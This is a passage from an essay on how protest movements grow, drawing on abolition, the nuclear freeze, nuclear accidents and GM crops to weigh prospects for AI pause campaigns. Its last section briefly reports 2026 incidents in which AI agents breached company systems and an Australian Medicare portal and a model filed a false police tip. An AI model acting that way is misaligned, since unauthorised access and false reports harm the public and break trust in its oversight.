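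The sociologist William Gamson observed that, in Olson's terms, working for somebody else's benefit is no more irrational than working for one's own, so both kinds of supporter need some other reason to take part. His evidence also suggested that groups working for outsiders succeeded about as often as groups working for themselves.

McCarthy and Zald thought conscience constituents were fickle, though, and considered this a serious drawback. People with wide-ranging concerns belong to several causes at once and can move on to the next. In 1971 Gary Marx and Michael Useem had compared the civil rights movement, the campaign to abolish slavery and the campaign against untouchability in India. In all three, outsiders were more likely than the beneficiaries to be active in other causes or to switch to them. Supporters who never meet one another are even less reliable, since only its mailings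 and the news tie them to the organisation. Many of the people who signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026 are presumably supporters of this kind.

When supporters with no direct stake join beneficiaries in local chapters, friendships form, but McCarthy and Zald expected tension too. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued for years about whether to fight its cases with black lawyers, who had symbolic value, or white lawyers, who at the time had better training.

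McCarthy and Zald's theory is about organisations more than crowds. They noted that groups which appeal mainly to conscience constituents, people who support a cause without standing to benefit directly from it, tend to ask them for money and use few of them for labour. That describes ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute better than it describes PauseAI. By this account, a cause could have many conscience constituents and still struggle to draw a large crowd to a protest.

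### Moral shocks

The animal rights movement is probably the purest modern example, because none of its members can benefit from the protections it seeks. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals had fewer than 100 members in 1980 and more than 250,000 by 1989. The sociologist James Jasper used the term "post-citizenship" for movements whose members seek protections for others. *Animal Rights as a Post-Citizenship Movement* explains that these movements often want to change private conduct as well as law, for instance by persuading people to give up meat or fur.

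Most researchers who study recruitment say that people join movements because someone they know asks them. Jasper and Poulsen (1995), in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends*, argued that people can also be drawn in by a moral shock, an event or piece of information that outrages them enough to make them want to act, even if they know nobody in the movement. A photograph of a monkey strapped into laboratory equipment can do this. In their view, the most effective shocks sum up a whole argument in a single powerful symbol.

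According to Walgrave and Verhulst (2011), in *Selection and response bias*, Jasper and Poulsen surveyed 273 anti-nuclear protesters at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California in 1984, and 270 people in New York and 30 in Berkeley at protests against animal experiments in 1988. Fewer of the animal rights protesters than the anti-nuclear protesters gave family, friends or earlier activism as reasons for being there. They had often joined because of something they had seen or read.

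The survey supports the claim that moral shocks recruit some strangers, but it can't show how often a shock works, because it did not include anyone who saw the same photographs and didn't join. Its response rate is also unknown, and people don't always remember accurately why they joined something.

Wrenn (2013) reviewed the research in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* and concluded that distressing images can help recruitment, but only where people's existing beliefs and identities support the message. Wrenn was writing about activists who want to end all use of animals. Where most people accept eating animals but want them treated kindly, a film of a filthy farm may persuade viewers to buy from a cleaner one. AI campaigners could have the same problem. Someone horrified by what an AI system did may conclude that the company should have tested it better,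 not that all the companies should stop.

Nearly everyone at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco seemed to know someone else there, which makes it look more like the anti-nuclear protest at Diablo Canyon than the animal rights protests. The AI campaigns have plenty of frightening arguments, but nothing yet that mobilises people as photographs did for animal rights.

### What predicts willingness to protest

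Psychologists have studied this question with questionnaires that measure how strongly people hold various beliefs and feelings, and how willing they are to protest or whether they already have. A meta-analysis pools many such studies to estimate the average relationship between the two.

van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, pooled 182 samples on three motives. Injustice is the belief or feeling that one's group is being treated unfairly. Group identity is how strongly someone feels they belong to a group or movement. Efficacy is the belief that acting together can change things. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the exercise with 403 samples and nearly 124,000 people, and added moral conviction as a fourth motive.

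Both meta-analyses report correlations, which run from 0, for no relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. In a sample where half the people feel strongly that something is unjust and half are willing to protest, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about two-thirds of those willing to protest also feel strongly about the injustice, compared with half if there were no correlation. The figures for 2021 come from Agostini and van Zomeren's online supplement, which separates what people did from what they said they supported or intended to do.

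| Motive | 2008, all measures | 2021, attitudes and intentions | 2021, behaviour | Behaviour samples, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group identity | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 72 |
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 49 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 48 |
| Moral conviction | Not included | 0.36 | 0.35 | 10 |

These relationships are medium-sized by the standards of psychology, but they leave most of the difference between people unexplained. The four motives together accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in collective action in the 2021 analysis, and the share would presumably be lower for behaviour alone.

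In the 2008 analysis, anger and resentment about an injustice correlated more strongly with collective action (0.49) than the other measures of injustice did (0.31), which were mostly cooler judgements that something was unfair. Identifying with a movement, or as an activist, predicted action better than identifying only with the disadvantaged group (0.43 against 0.34). A sympathiser who agrees in a survey that AI companies are behaving recklessly may therefore be less likely to act than one who is angry about it and thinks of themselves as a campaigner.

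Moral conviction is the most interesting motive in the table for a campaign whose supporters lack a direct stake, because it is the only one that predicted behaviour as well as it predicted intentions. But the behaviour figure rests on ten samples, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.46. At the bottom of that range, moral conviction would predict behaviour no better than the other motives, so the figure does not establish that people with moral reasons are the ones who turn up.

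Most of this evidence is correlational. People who feel part of a movement go to its marches, but marching also makes people feel part of it, and a questionnaire filled in once cannot separate the two effects. Van Zomeren and colleagues compared studies that allowed some causal conclusion with studies that did not, and found similar results for injustice (0.37 and 0.36) and efficacy (0.36 in both). For identity, the causal studies gave a lower figure, 0.30 against 0.41, though the difference could be chance. They counted a study as causal if it had manipulated the motive or if the motive predicted later action, though the second kind is weaker evidence. In the 2021 analysis, fewer than ten samples for each motive allowed a causal conclusion, out of 81 for moral conviction and more than 200 for each of the others.

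The 2008 analysis covered only people protesting against a disadvantage to their own group, such as students facing higher fees, so nearly all of them had some stake. Agostini and van Zomeren found that the same motives also predict action by advantaged people who act in solidarity with others, which suggests that conscience can sustain a movement. It is much less clear whether these findings apply to a danger that threatens everybody equally, where there is no disadvantaged group to belong to or help.

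### British abolition

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, sees the British campaign against slavery as a historical model. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the campaign changed the public's mind very quickly and won even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish. Abolition is a good test of whether people will act for others, because most of its supporters stood to gain nothing and some paid more for their sugar.

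In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met at a London printer's shop and formed a committee to abolish the slave trade. Britain was then the leading slave-trading nation. Within about a year Parliament had received some 100 petitions against the trade. Manchester's petition had more than 10,000 signatures, from a town of perhaps 50,000 people. In 1792, when Great Britain had about 10 million inhabitants, campaigners sent 519 petitions with around 390,000 names. The same share of the United Kingdom's population today would be roughly 2.7 million people, about twenty times the 134,015 signatures that the Future of Life Institute's statement had collected worldwide.

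Religious networks account for much of this speed. The Quakers already had meetings in towns across the country, and their members trusted one another and corresponded regularly, so the committee could send a pamphlet to a local contact and expect him or her to act on it. Methodist and Baptist networks later played much the same role on a larger scale. A campaign that had to find supporters one at a time could hardly have collected names from all over Britain within months.

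The sugar boycott began after the House of Commons voted down a bill to end the slave trade in 1791. William Fox, a bookseller, argued in a pamphlet that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. The arithmetic was doubtful, because one family's abstention would hardly have changed what a slave trader did. But it gave each household an estimate of what its own sacrifice would achieve, which people in the situation Olson described lack. The boycott also gave women, who had no vote, a way to support the campaign every day. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's main travelling organiser, estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar. He was not neutral and had no way to count them, so the real number may have been a good deal lower.

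Most British people had never seen a slave ship, so campaigners printed a diagram of the *Brookes*, a Liverpool ship, with 482 people drawn lying side by side on its decks. On some voyages it had carried more than 600. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it, which meant audiences could question him in person. These were all moral shocks, though the term only came into use two centuries later.

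Miller describes the campaign as quick, which is true of the change in public opinion, but Parliament did not prohibit the slave trade until 1807. The campaign peaked in 1792 and collapsed soon afterwards, when Britain went to war with revolutionary France and popular agitation of any kind began to look like treason. The 1807 Act passed with far less petitioning, largely thanks to a sympathetic government and clever work in Parliament. Slavery itself remained legal in the colonies until the Act of 1833, which followed another round of petitions, signed by more than a million people. Even then Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation and made most of the freed people work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Transformer points out that a timetable like this would be too slow for anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon.

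Some historians dispute that conscience was decisive. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery when the West Indian sugar economy was in decline and no longer worth protecting. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving in 1807 and that abolition damaged them. Most historians now seem closer to Drescher on the economics. But this debate is about why Parliament acted. Even if Williams were right, his account would not explain why so many people in Manchester, a cotton town that profited from slavery, signed a petition against it.

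Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the colony's brutal suppression of the revolt helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. So abolition involved both a movement of conscience constituents in Britain and resistance by the people with the most at stake.

The comparison between abolitionism and campaigns against AI is weakest on the testimony of victims. Enslaved people were suffering at the time and could describe it. Nobody can yet testify as a victim of a future AI catastrophe, and nobody ever will if the campaigners succeed or turn out to be wrong. The picture of the slave ship *Brookes* showed something that had happened, whereas a picture of an AI catastrophe illustrates a forecast, which a sceptic can decline to believe. Artists and writers whose work AI companies have used can testify, but to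 a different and smaller harm.

The abolition movement shows that very many people will make small sacrifices for strangers who can never repay them, but it provides little evidence about whether people will make them to prevent a danger that has not arrived.

### How the nuclear freeze grew

The campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze is probably the closest precedent for the AI campaigns. The danger was in the future, threatened everyone, and would have been total. Under the freeze, the United States and the Soviet Union would have stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons but kept the more than 50,000 warheads they already had, much as a pause on frontier AI would leave existing systems in use.

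In 1979 several American peace groups were promoting a unilateral US moratorium on new nuclear weapons. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told a meeting of activists that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. The groups liked the idea and asked for a written proposal, which Forsberg began drafting that December. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," Forsberg later told Time for its article *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Stop the AI Race's original demand, that each laboratory pause if all the others do, has the same structure and answers the same objection to stopping alone.

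The *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980 and attracted little attention until a vote in Massachusetts, where citizens can put advisory questions on the ballot. Activists at the Traprock Peace Center, in the west of the state, saw that a ballot question would give them a reason to talk to everybody. One of the organisers told WGBH, in *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, that they collected the signatures and then campaigned through house meetings, rallies and television spots. In November 1980 voters in three state senate districts approved the freeze by 59 to 41 per cent, on the same day that Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up, won the presidency. Randy Kehler, one of the activists, concluded that a vote for Reagan was not necessarily a vote for the arms race.

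Next, 17 Vermont towns put the freeze on the agenda of their annual meetings in 1981, and all of them backed it, according to the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that had helped start the campaign. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, Wittner reports. Time counted 257 New England town meetings and 31 city councils in favour that spring. By September the count was 446 town meetings, 276 city councils and 17 state legislatures, according to Facing South (1982), a magazine sympathetic to the campaign.

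On 12 June 1982 the nuclear freeze campaign and its allies marched in New York during a United Nations meeting there on disarmament. Facing South says up to a million people came, while a textbook, Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, says 750,000. Even by the lower figure, it was the largest demonstration in American history at that time. The official theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", so some marchers may have come mainly to protest Reagan's cuts to social programmes, which did cost particular people money.

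That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and 37 cities and counties. Macmillan's companion page of documents says that 30 per cent of American voters considered it, while Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) says that a third of the electorate took part. Only about four in ten eligible Americans voted in 1982, so both figures are probably shares of the people who voted, not of everyone eligible. The freeze passed in all ten states except Arizona. It won every county in New Jersey but got just 52 per cent of the vote in California.

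The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, after heavy lobbying by Reagan. In December Congress refused to pay for immediate production of the MX, a new long-range missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the campaign with this and said no modern president had ever lost such a vote on a major weapon. Congress had only delayed the money, however. In May 1983 the House finally passed a freeze resolution, by 278 votes to 149. It did not bind the president, and an amendment would have let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House released money for the MX. The Senate set the freeze aside in October.

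The New York march took place 26 months after Forsberg's pamphlet. PauseAI has existed for longer than that, and its largest march drew about 1,000 people. But the freeze campaign had a head start, because Forsberg was speaking to organisations that had campaigned for peace for decades and already had members, offices and mailing lists.

### Why it grew

One explanation for the freeze campaign's sudden growth in late 1981 and 1982 is that members of the new Reagan administration talked loosely about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, which frightened people who had not thought about the subject for years. It is hard to find a better explanation for the timing, because there were nearly as many warheads in 1979 as in 1982 and the proposal had been available since April 1980. Western Europe had huge protests in the same period over American missiles that NATO planned to station there, and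 those protesters were not asking for Forsberg's freeze. Reagan's presidency cannot explain the first votes in Massachusetts, though, because they were held before he took office.

The sociologist David Meyer has made this argument more general. In *Protest Cycles and Political Process*, he observes that small groups of Americans have protested against nuclear weapons ever since 1945, but that their concern has only occasionally spread to a wider public and reached Congress. He attributes the difference mainly to the political context. *Peace Protest and Policy* links the movement's rises and falls to changes in government policy in particular. When an administration negotiates about arms, the experts who favour restraint have jobs and influence, and see no need to mobilise the public. When Reagan shut many of them out, they lent their authority to the activists, and protest began to look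 respectable.

This helps to explain the role of experts, which is often treated as a separate cause. Physicians for Social Responsibility described what a single warhead would do to the hospitals of a named city, and the Union of Concerned Scientists organised events on campuses. Doctors and physicists were hard to dismiss as cranks. But both organisations had existed since the 1960s, so their founding can't be what changed.

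Churches gave the campaign meeting space and participants. The Catholic bishops' pastoral letter on nuclear war was a remarkable endorsement because the bishops were not seen as radical, but they issued the final version only in May 1983, almost a year after the New York march. Their support probably sustained and widened the movement more than it started it.

The demand was also simple. Most arms control proposals required some knowledge of missile throw-weights, but anybody could understand a freeze and vote on it at a town meeting in an evening. Because it was bilateral, the freeze was easier to defend against the charge that it would leave America defenceless, though opponents still made that charge. An organiser told WGBH that opponents in New Hampshire formed an Association for Freedom through Strength, copied the campaigners' methods and had the help of the state's largest newspaper,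 which attacked the freeze daily before the 1983 town meetings.

These explanations are broadly compatible, and because the freeze is a single case, nobody can say what would have happened if one of the factors had been missing. Still, the timing suggests an order of importance. The simple demand and the existing organisations were in place first and achieved little on their own for over a year, except in western Massachusetts. They seem to have let the campaign make use of a political change it had not caused. If that is right, the small AI marches of 2026 are weak evidence about how large such marches could become. Meyer's account would lead one to expect small marches when the political context is unfavourable, as it is in most years.

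### Worry without action

Psychologists in the 1980s wondered why so few people acted against a danger as large as nuclear war. Susan Fiske reviewed the research in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The typical American expected a nuclear war to be horrifying and did not expect to survive it, yet seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Most supported a nuclear freeze when asked. Activists, by contrast, often thought about nuclear war and believed ordinary people could do something about it.

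*The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, people preparing to live through a war. Both groups took the danger seriously. The activists tended to think that citizens could prevent a war and had a moral responsibility to try, while the survivalists believed they could survive one.

This agrees with the meta-analyses, where efficacy and moral conviction both predict action, and it has the same weakness, which is that activism may well teach people that activism works. Still, it suggests that a campaign which only makes people more afraid of AI could produce more survivalists, or more people who avoid the subject. The freeze campaign gave people a way to act as well as a reason to be afraid. Someone who went to a Vermont town meeting in March 1982 could raise a hand, see most of the neighbours do the same, and read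 about the result in the newspaper.

### Why it declined

By the end of 1984, neither superpower had frozen any part of its nuclear arsenal, and the freeze movement had largely disappeared from the streets and the news. Reagan had been re-elected, winning 49 of 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

The dates do not fit very well with the simplest explanation for the movement's decline, that arms talks satisfied the public. Talks on long-range weapons began on 29 June 1982, less than three weeks after the New York march, and the movement kept growing for months. The Soviet Union walked out of the negotiations at the end of 1983, so there were hardly any talks during the year in which the movement faded. Reagan did change his tone, which a president can do without conceding anything to a campaign. He had stopped speculating about nuclear war, had proposed a defence against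 missiles in March 1983, and gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. People who had marched because the president scared them may have stopped because they were less afraid of him.

Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, puts more weight on how American politics absorbs its critics. The constitutional system that James Madison helped design gives dissidents many ways to take part, such as elections, committee hearings and lobbying the 535 members of Congress, but very few ways to change policy quickly. The freeze campaign used most of these channels. It held a mass lobby in Washington in 1983 and went into electoral work, according to civilresistance.info's summary of a book Meyer edited with Thomas Rochon. Politicians adopted the word "freeze" and softened its meaning. A congressman could vote for the freeze resolution in early May and for the MX missile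 at the end of the month, and claim to support both sides.

Meyer and Laschever's *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America* lists five channels for this kind of absorption: individuals, ideas, laws, new government bodies and formal recognition of campaign groups. Individuals and ideas were the most important for the freeze. Its organisers went to work for candidates, and its central idea became one of dozens of promises in the Democratic platform. The Democrats then lost the election. Tying a cause to one party carries other risks too, as later antiwar movements discovered.

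Absorption also had benefits. A movement cannot get a resolution through the House without dealing with politicians, and some historians, including Wittner, think the pressure of these years helped push Reagan towards the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. That claim is hard to test because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, changed Soviet policy during the same period.

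The third explanation, that attention faded, is true in a sense, but it may describe the decline more than explain it. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City, yet no second New York march followed, so attention alone was evidently not enough. By then people had marched, voted in record numbers and won in the House, but weapons production continued. Anyone who had joined believing that ordinary people could stop the arms race had good reason to doubt it.

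Supporters do not seem to have changed their minds about the policy. In 1984 more than two-thirds of Americans still told pollsters they wanted a nuclear freeze.

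## Accidents and other trigger events

Opponents of nuclear power could point to real accidents, while the nuclear freeze campaign had to ask people to imagine a war. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 made news around the world. Activists call such accidents trigger events, meaning sudden, widely noticed events that draw attention to a grievance. Some people who worry about AI expect that a trigger event will eventually bring out the crowds that arguments have not. The nuclear accidents suggest that they may be partly right, since protest grew enormously in some places, mostly where a campaign was already under way, and hardly at all in others.

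### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, overheated and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, and it had no detectable effect on anyone's health. But for several days nobody knew whether the accident would get worse. A spokesman for the operating company ruled out a meltdown, and soon afterwards the federal regulator said one was possible, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. More than 100,000 people left the area.

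The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the surrounding communities and in 1981 described the accident as a suddenly imposed grievance, meaning a dramatic, well-publicised event, such as a disaster, a court ruling or an act of official violence, that suddenly gives people a new complaint. Protest around Harrisburg rose steeply after the accident, although local people had presumably not acquired much more money, free time or organising skill overnight. This is hard to reconcile with McCarthy and Zald's theory, in which every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement, so one more grievance should make little difference.

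Some local opposition predated the accident, though. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert formed in 1977, according to its *Press Packet*. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compared activists from four groups that formed in response to the accident and found two separate paths into protest. Even a single accident may therefore turn residents into activists in more than one way.

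Elsewhere in the country, too, campaigns against nuclear power were under way before the accident. Police had arrested hundreds of protesters at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. When the Three Mile Island reactor melted down, the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the Seabrook plant, was working from a second-floor office with little money and a mimeograph machine, according to a member's account in Waging Nonviolence (2024). The accident was followed by much larger crowds, with about 65,000 people marching against nuclear power in Washington that May and 200,000 rallying in New York in September, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Three Mile Island accident*. The New York rally coincided with five nights of "No Nukes" concerts at Madison Square Garden, so some people may have come for reasons other than fear of reactors.

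How much the Three Mile Island accident changed public opinion depends on which question pollsters asked. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants before the accident and 30 per cent opposed it, while immediately afterwards the two sides were level at about 45 per cent. But opposition had already been rising for months, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. In October 1978 the pollster Harris found Americans opposed to a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 to 35 per cent, and a survey shortly after the accident gave almost the same result. Perhaps the people who changed their minds were mainly those who had supported building more plants but already opposed having one in their own community.

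Nine days after the Harrisburg nuclear accident, the city of Austin, Texas, voted on whether to leave a nuclear project. Nearly 60 per cent had favoured the project in a February poll. Its opponents got 49 per cent of the vote, according to The Dickinsonian's *After Harrisburg nuclear incident anti-nuke campaign gains speed* (1979). They lost even though the timing was very favourable to them.

### How many neighbours joined in

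People who lived near Three Mile Island had a strong personal stake, for most of the same reasons that people facing the military draft did. The danger was close, they knew which company was responsible, and they had a specific decision to fight, because the company wanted to restart Unit 1, the reactor that the accident had not damaged.

Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, examined how many residents took action after the accident. Only 5 per cent were undecided about restarting the reactor, but 87 per cent of those opposed and 98 per cent of those in favour took no part in organised campaigning.

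Olson's theory predicts this sort of result, but it explains only some of the inactivity. About a quarter of the inactive residents left the work to others, as Olson would expect. Slightly more did not know that there was an active group to join, even though the accident had been on the national news for a week. Those who joined were more liberal, had followed politics more closely before the accident, and were more likely to have opposed nuclear power already.

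One in eight is a high rate compared with most causes, but the figure is rough, because Walsh and Warland counted only members of an organisation as activists. A resident who wrote angry letters alone would have counted as a free rider. Still, an AI accident would probably mobilise a smaller share of the people who heard about it, since most of them would live far away.

In May 1982, voters in three counties near Three Mile Island opposed restarting the plant's Unit 1 by two to one, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Neighbors vote to keep Pennsylvania A-plant shut* (1982) reported. The vote was not binding. Unit 1 restarted in 1985, and many residents gave up when they realised that even sympathetic legislators could not keep it closed, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Shocking Disregard*.

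### Chernobyl in four countries

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 alarmed many countries at once, so researchers can compare their reactions. With an accident that alarms only one country, they cannot tell what would have happened without a campaign already in place. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, using reports from one national newspaper in each country. If a suddenly imposed grievance were enough to mobilise people, all four countries should have reacted in much the same way.

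West Germany had a surge of mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons, while Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France, the number of protests rose slightly but attendance did not rise much. The few rallies in the Netherlands attracted only a few dozen people each.

Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that differences in radiation cannot explain this. Germany and Switzerland did receive larger average doses than France and the Netherlands in the first year, as we would expect if exposure mattered. But they reply that nobody could measure the averages in the first weeks, when radiation varied enormously from place to place and parts of France recorded up to 400 times the normal level. Large crowds also protested at Brokdorf, in a part of northern Germany that the fallout had barely touched. This is a good answer, but four countries are too few to rule out some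 effect of exposure.

The state of each country's campaign fits the pattern better. Germans were already fighting a plan to build a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before Chernobyl. The campaign therefore had members, national attention and a particular building to oppose. Protest looked necessary because the federal government remained firmly in favour of the plant. It also looked as though it might succeed, because the opposition Social Democrats had come out against the plant in 1984 and some politicians in the governing parties expressed doubts after the accident.

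In France all the major parties supported nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear movement had been weak since 1981, when the Socialists took office and broke their promises to change course. The Dutch movement had largely demobilised after failing to close the country's two reactors. An election was also coming, and the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors. The Swiss government did the same that October with its most controversial project, at Kaiseraugst, which left campaigners there without a target.

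Most people could learn about the radiation only from officials and the news, and officials disagreed. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities kept children off the grass and lettuces stayed in the fields, while around Strasbourg, on the French side, the authorities passed very similar lettuces as harmless. The French state could keep its official message more or less consistent. The German federal government also said there was no acute danger, but it could not stop state and local governments from closing playgrounds and swimming pools.

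Before the accident, countries also differed in how people framed nuclear power, that is, in what they thought was wrong with it and whom they blamed. Koopmans and Duyvendak doubted that the difference arose because some campaigners argued better than others. Movements across Europe shared the same slogans and laughing-sun badge. The claim that nuclear power would lead to a police state came from France, where it persuaded few people, but became a major theme in Germany. Koopmans and Duyvendak thought politics determined which arguments caught on, and compared public opinion in each country with how much of its 1974 nuclear programme it had built.

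| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Share of 1974 plan realised by 1988 | Protest participants per million people, 1975–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 points | −3 points | 103% | 9,000 |
| Switzerland | −2 points | 10 points | 84% | 24,000 |
| West Germany | 11 points | 19 points | 72% | 26,000 |
| Netherlands | 26 points | 27 points | 11% | 15,000 |

Net opposition is the percentage who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990 instead of surveys.

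Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that people who see no chance of stopping something gradually stop seeing it as a problem, while victories convince them that it was a problem all along. Protest was most common where campaigners had won something but still had plenty left to fight for. This is plausible, but many theories could fit four countries. Italy, which they also discuss, fits the first part of their argument badly. Italians favoured nuclear power by 24 points in 1978 and opposed it by 46 points in 1987. They voted against it in referendums that November, and the government then closed the remaining plants. Opinion there seems to have changed before campaigners won, and Chernobyl is the obvious reason.

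Koopmans and Duyvendak warn that researchers study the accidents that people protested about and forget the others. Major leaks at Windscale in Britain, the contamination of a large area of the Urals and a partial meltdown in an American reactor all attracted little attention at the time. Three Mile Island is one of the few accidents that became famous, although it killed nobody and some earlier American accidents had killed people. Using it to predict the effect of an AI accident may therefore overestimate the public reaction.

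### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and Germany again reacted more strongly than its neighbours. The German anti-nuclear campaign was already active because Angela Merkel's government had decided the previous autumn to keep the country's reactors running longer. Campaigners had already planned a human chain of tens of thousands of people near Stuttgart for 12 March, which turned out to be the day after the earthquake.

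Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors offline. About 200,000 people marched in German cities two weeks after the accident, and the next day the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, although the last three ran until April 2023. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so Merkel had an existing policy to return to.

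After the Fukushima accident, France kept its reactors and Britain went on planning new ones. In Japan, where people had by far the most at stake, large protests took longer to develop. A march in Tokyo six months after the accident drew tens of thousands, and larger protests followed in the summer of 2012, when the government moved to restart two reactors at Oi. As at Three Mile Island, a proposed restart gave people a specific decision to oppose.

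### Genetically modified crops

Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops had no accident of its own. Environmental groups had questioned the technology since the 1980s, but most people had taken no notice. Campaigners could not point to anyone harmed by GM food, yet the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

The change began in March 1996, when the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably infected people and killed some of them. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Although BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, it gave people a reason to distrust officials who vouched for new foods, and the first genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe that same year. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The cloning was also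 unrelated to GM food, but it made worries about tampering with nature front-page news.

Campaigners took advantage of the mood by leafleting shoppers, blocking ships and destroying trial crops, and newspaper coverage became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Several governments banned crops that the EU had already approved. In March 1998 Iceland, a British supermarket chain, announced it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and most of its large competitors followed the next spring. The supermarkets gave up little, because GM soya offered shoppers nothing they would miss.

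National governments also had a say in each new approval at the European level. In June 1999 five of them said they would block further approvals until the rules were stricter, which made an unofficial moratorium explicit. Its effects continued after it ended, and by 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

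The moratorium on GM crops may not have depended on BSE, even though BSE came first. Green parties entered the French government in 1997 and the German government in 1998, and their ministers might have obstructed GM crops anyway. Still, distrust of regulators probably links BSE to the moratorium. Distrust also made Three Mile Island worse, when officials kept contradicting one another.

A participant in several early AI protests later surveyed six historians and studied the GM campaign for lessons, concluding that trigger events had mattered a great deal but did not need to be disasters, or even to involve the technology. For AI, the researcher suggested a strike by safety researchers, mass redundancies or a machine passing some symbolic test. But nobody could know when such an event would come, and AI campaigners lacked allies in government, which the researcher thought mattered most. No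 party in power then supported a pause. Consumer pressure also looked less promising than it had been with supermarkets, because AI companies were willing to lose large sums in the hope of much greater profits later. The researcher judged that a pause would be hard to win within a few years.

Shoppers lost nothing by refusing GM soya, but many people use AI every day and would not want to give it up. Campaigners would have to reassure anyone who heard the word "ban" that they could keep the systems they had.

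### The incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents were widely reported in 2026. In July, AI agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but that the government did not hear about it until September. Also in July, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). People also often cite an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions.

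Neither the Philadelphia tip nor the Medicare breach can explain why San Francisco's largest AI march of the year took place on 11 July, because the public had not yet heard of them. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October. The September news coverage is a more plausible trigger. Sign-ups to PauseAI's British campaign surged after it, but turnout then fell in San Francisco and rose in London.

The timing does not show that the incidents affected turnout. London's protests had been growing since 2023 and might have grown in November anyway, while San Francisco's turnout might have been even smaller without the incidents. The September coverage also mixed reports of hacking with researchers' warnings about extinction, so even a sharp rise in turnout everywhere would not show which had prompted people to protest. Search figures would have the same weakness, and some people would be searching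 only to find out whether their data was safe.

Campaigners could make little use of the incidents because few people could name anyone who had been hurt. The Australian prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor, and the Philadelphia website marked the false tip as spam. By contrast, an attack that left pensioners without money for a month would give reporters thousands of people to interview.

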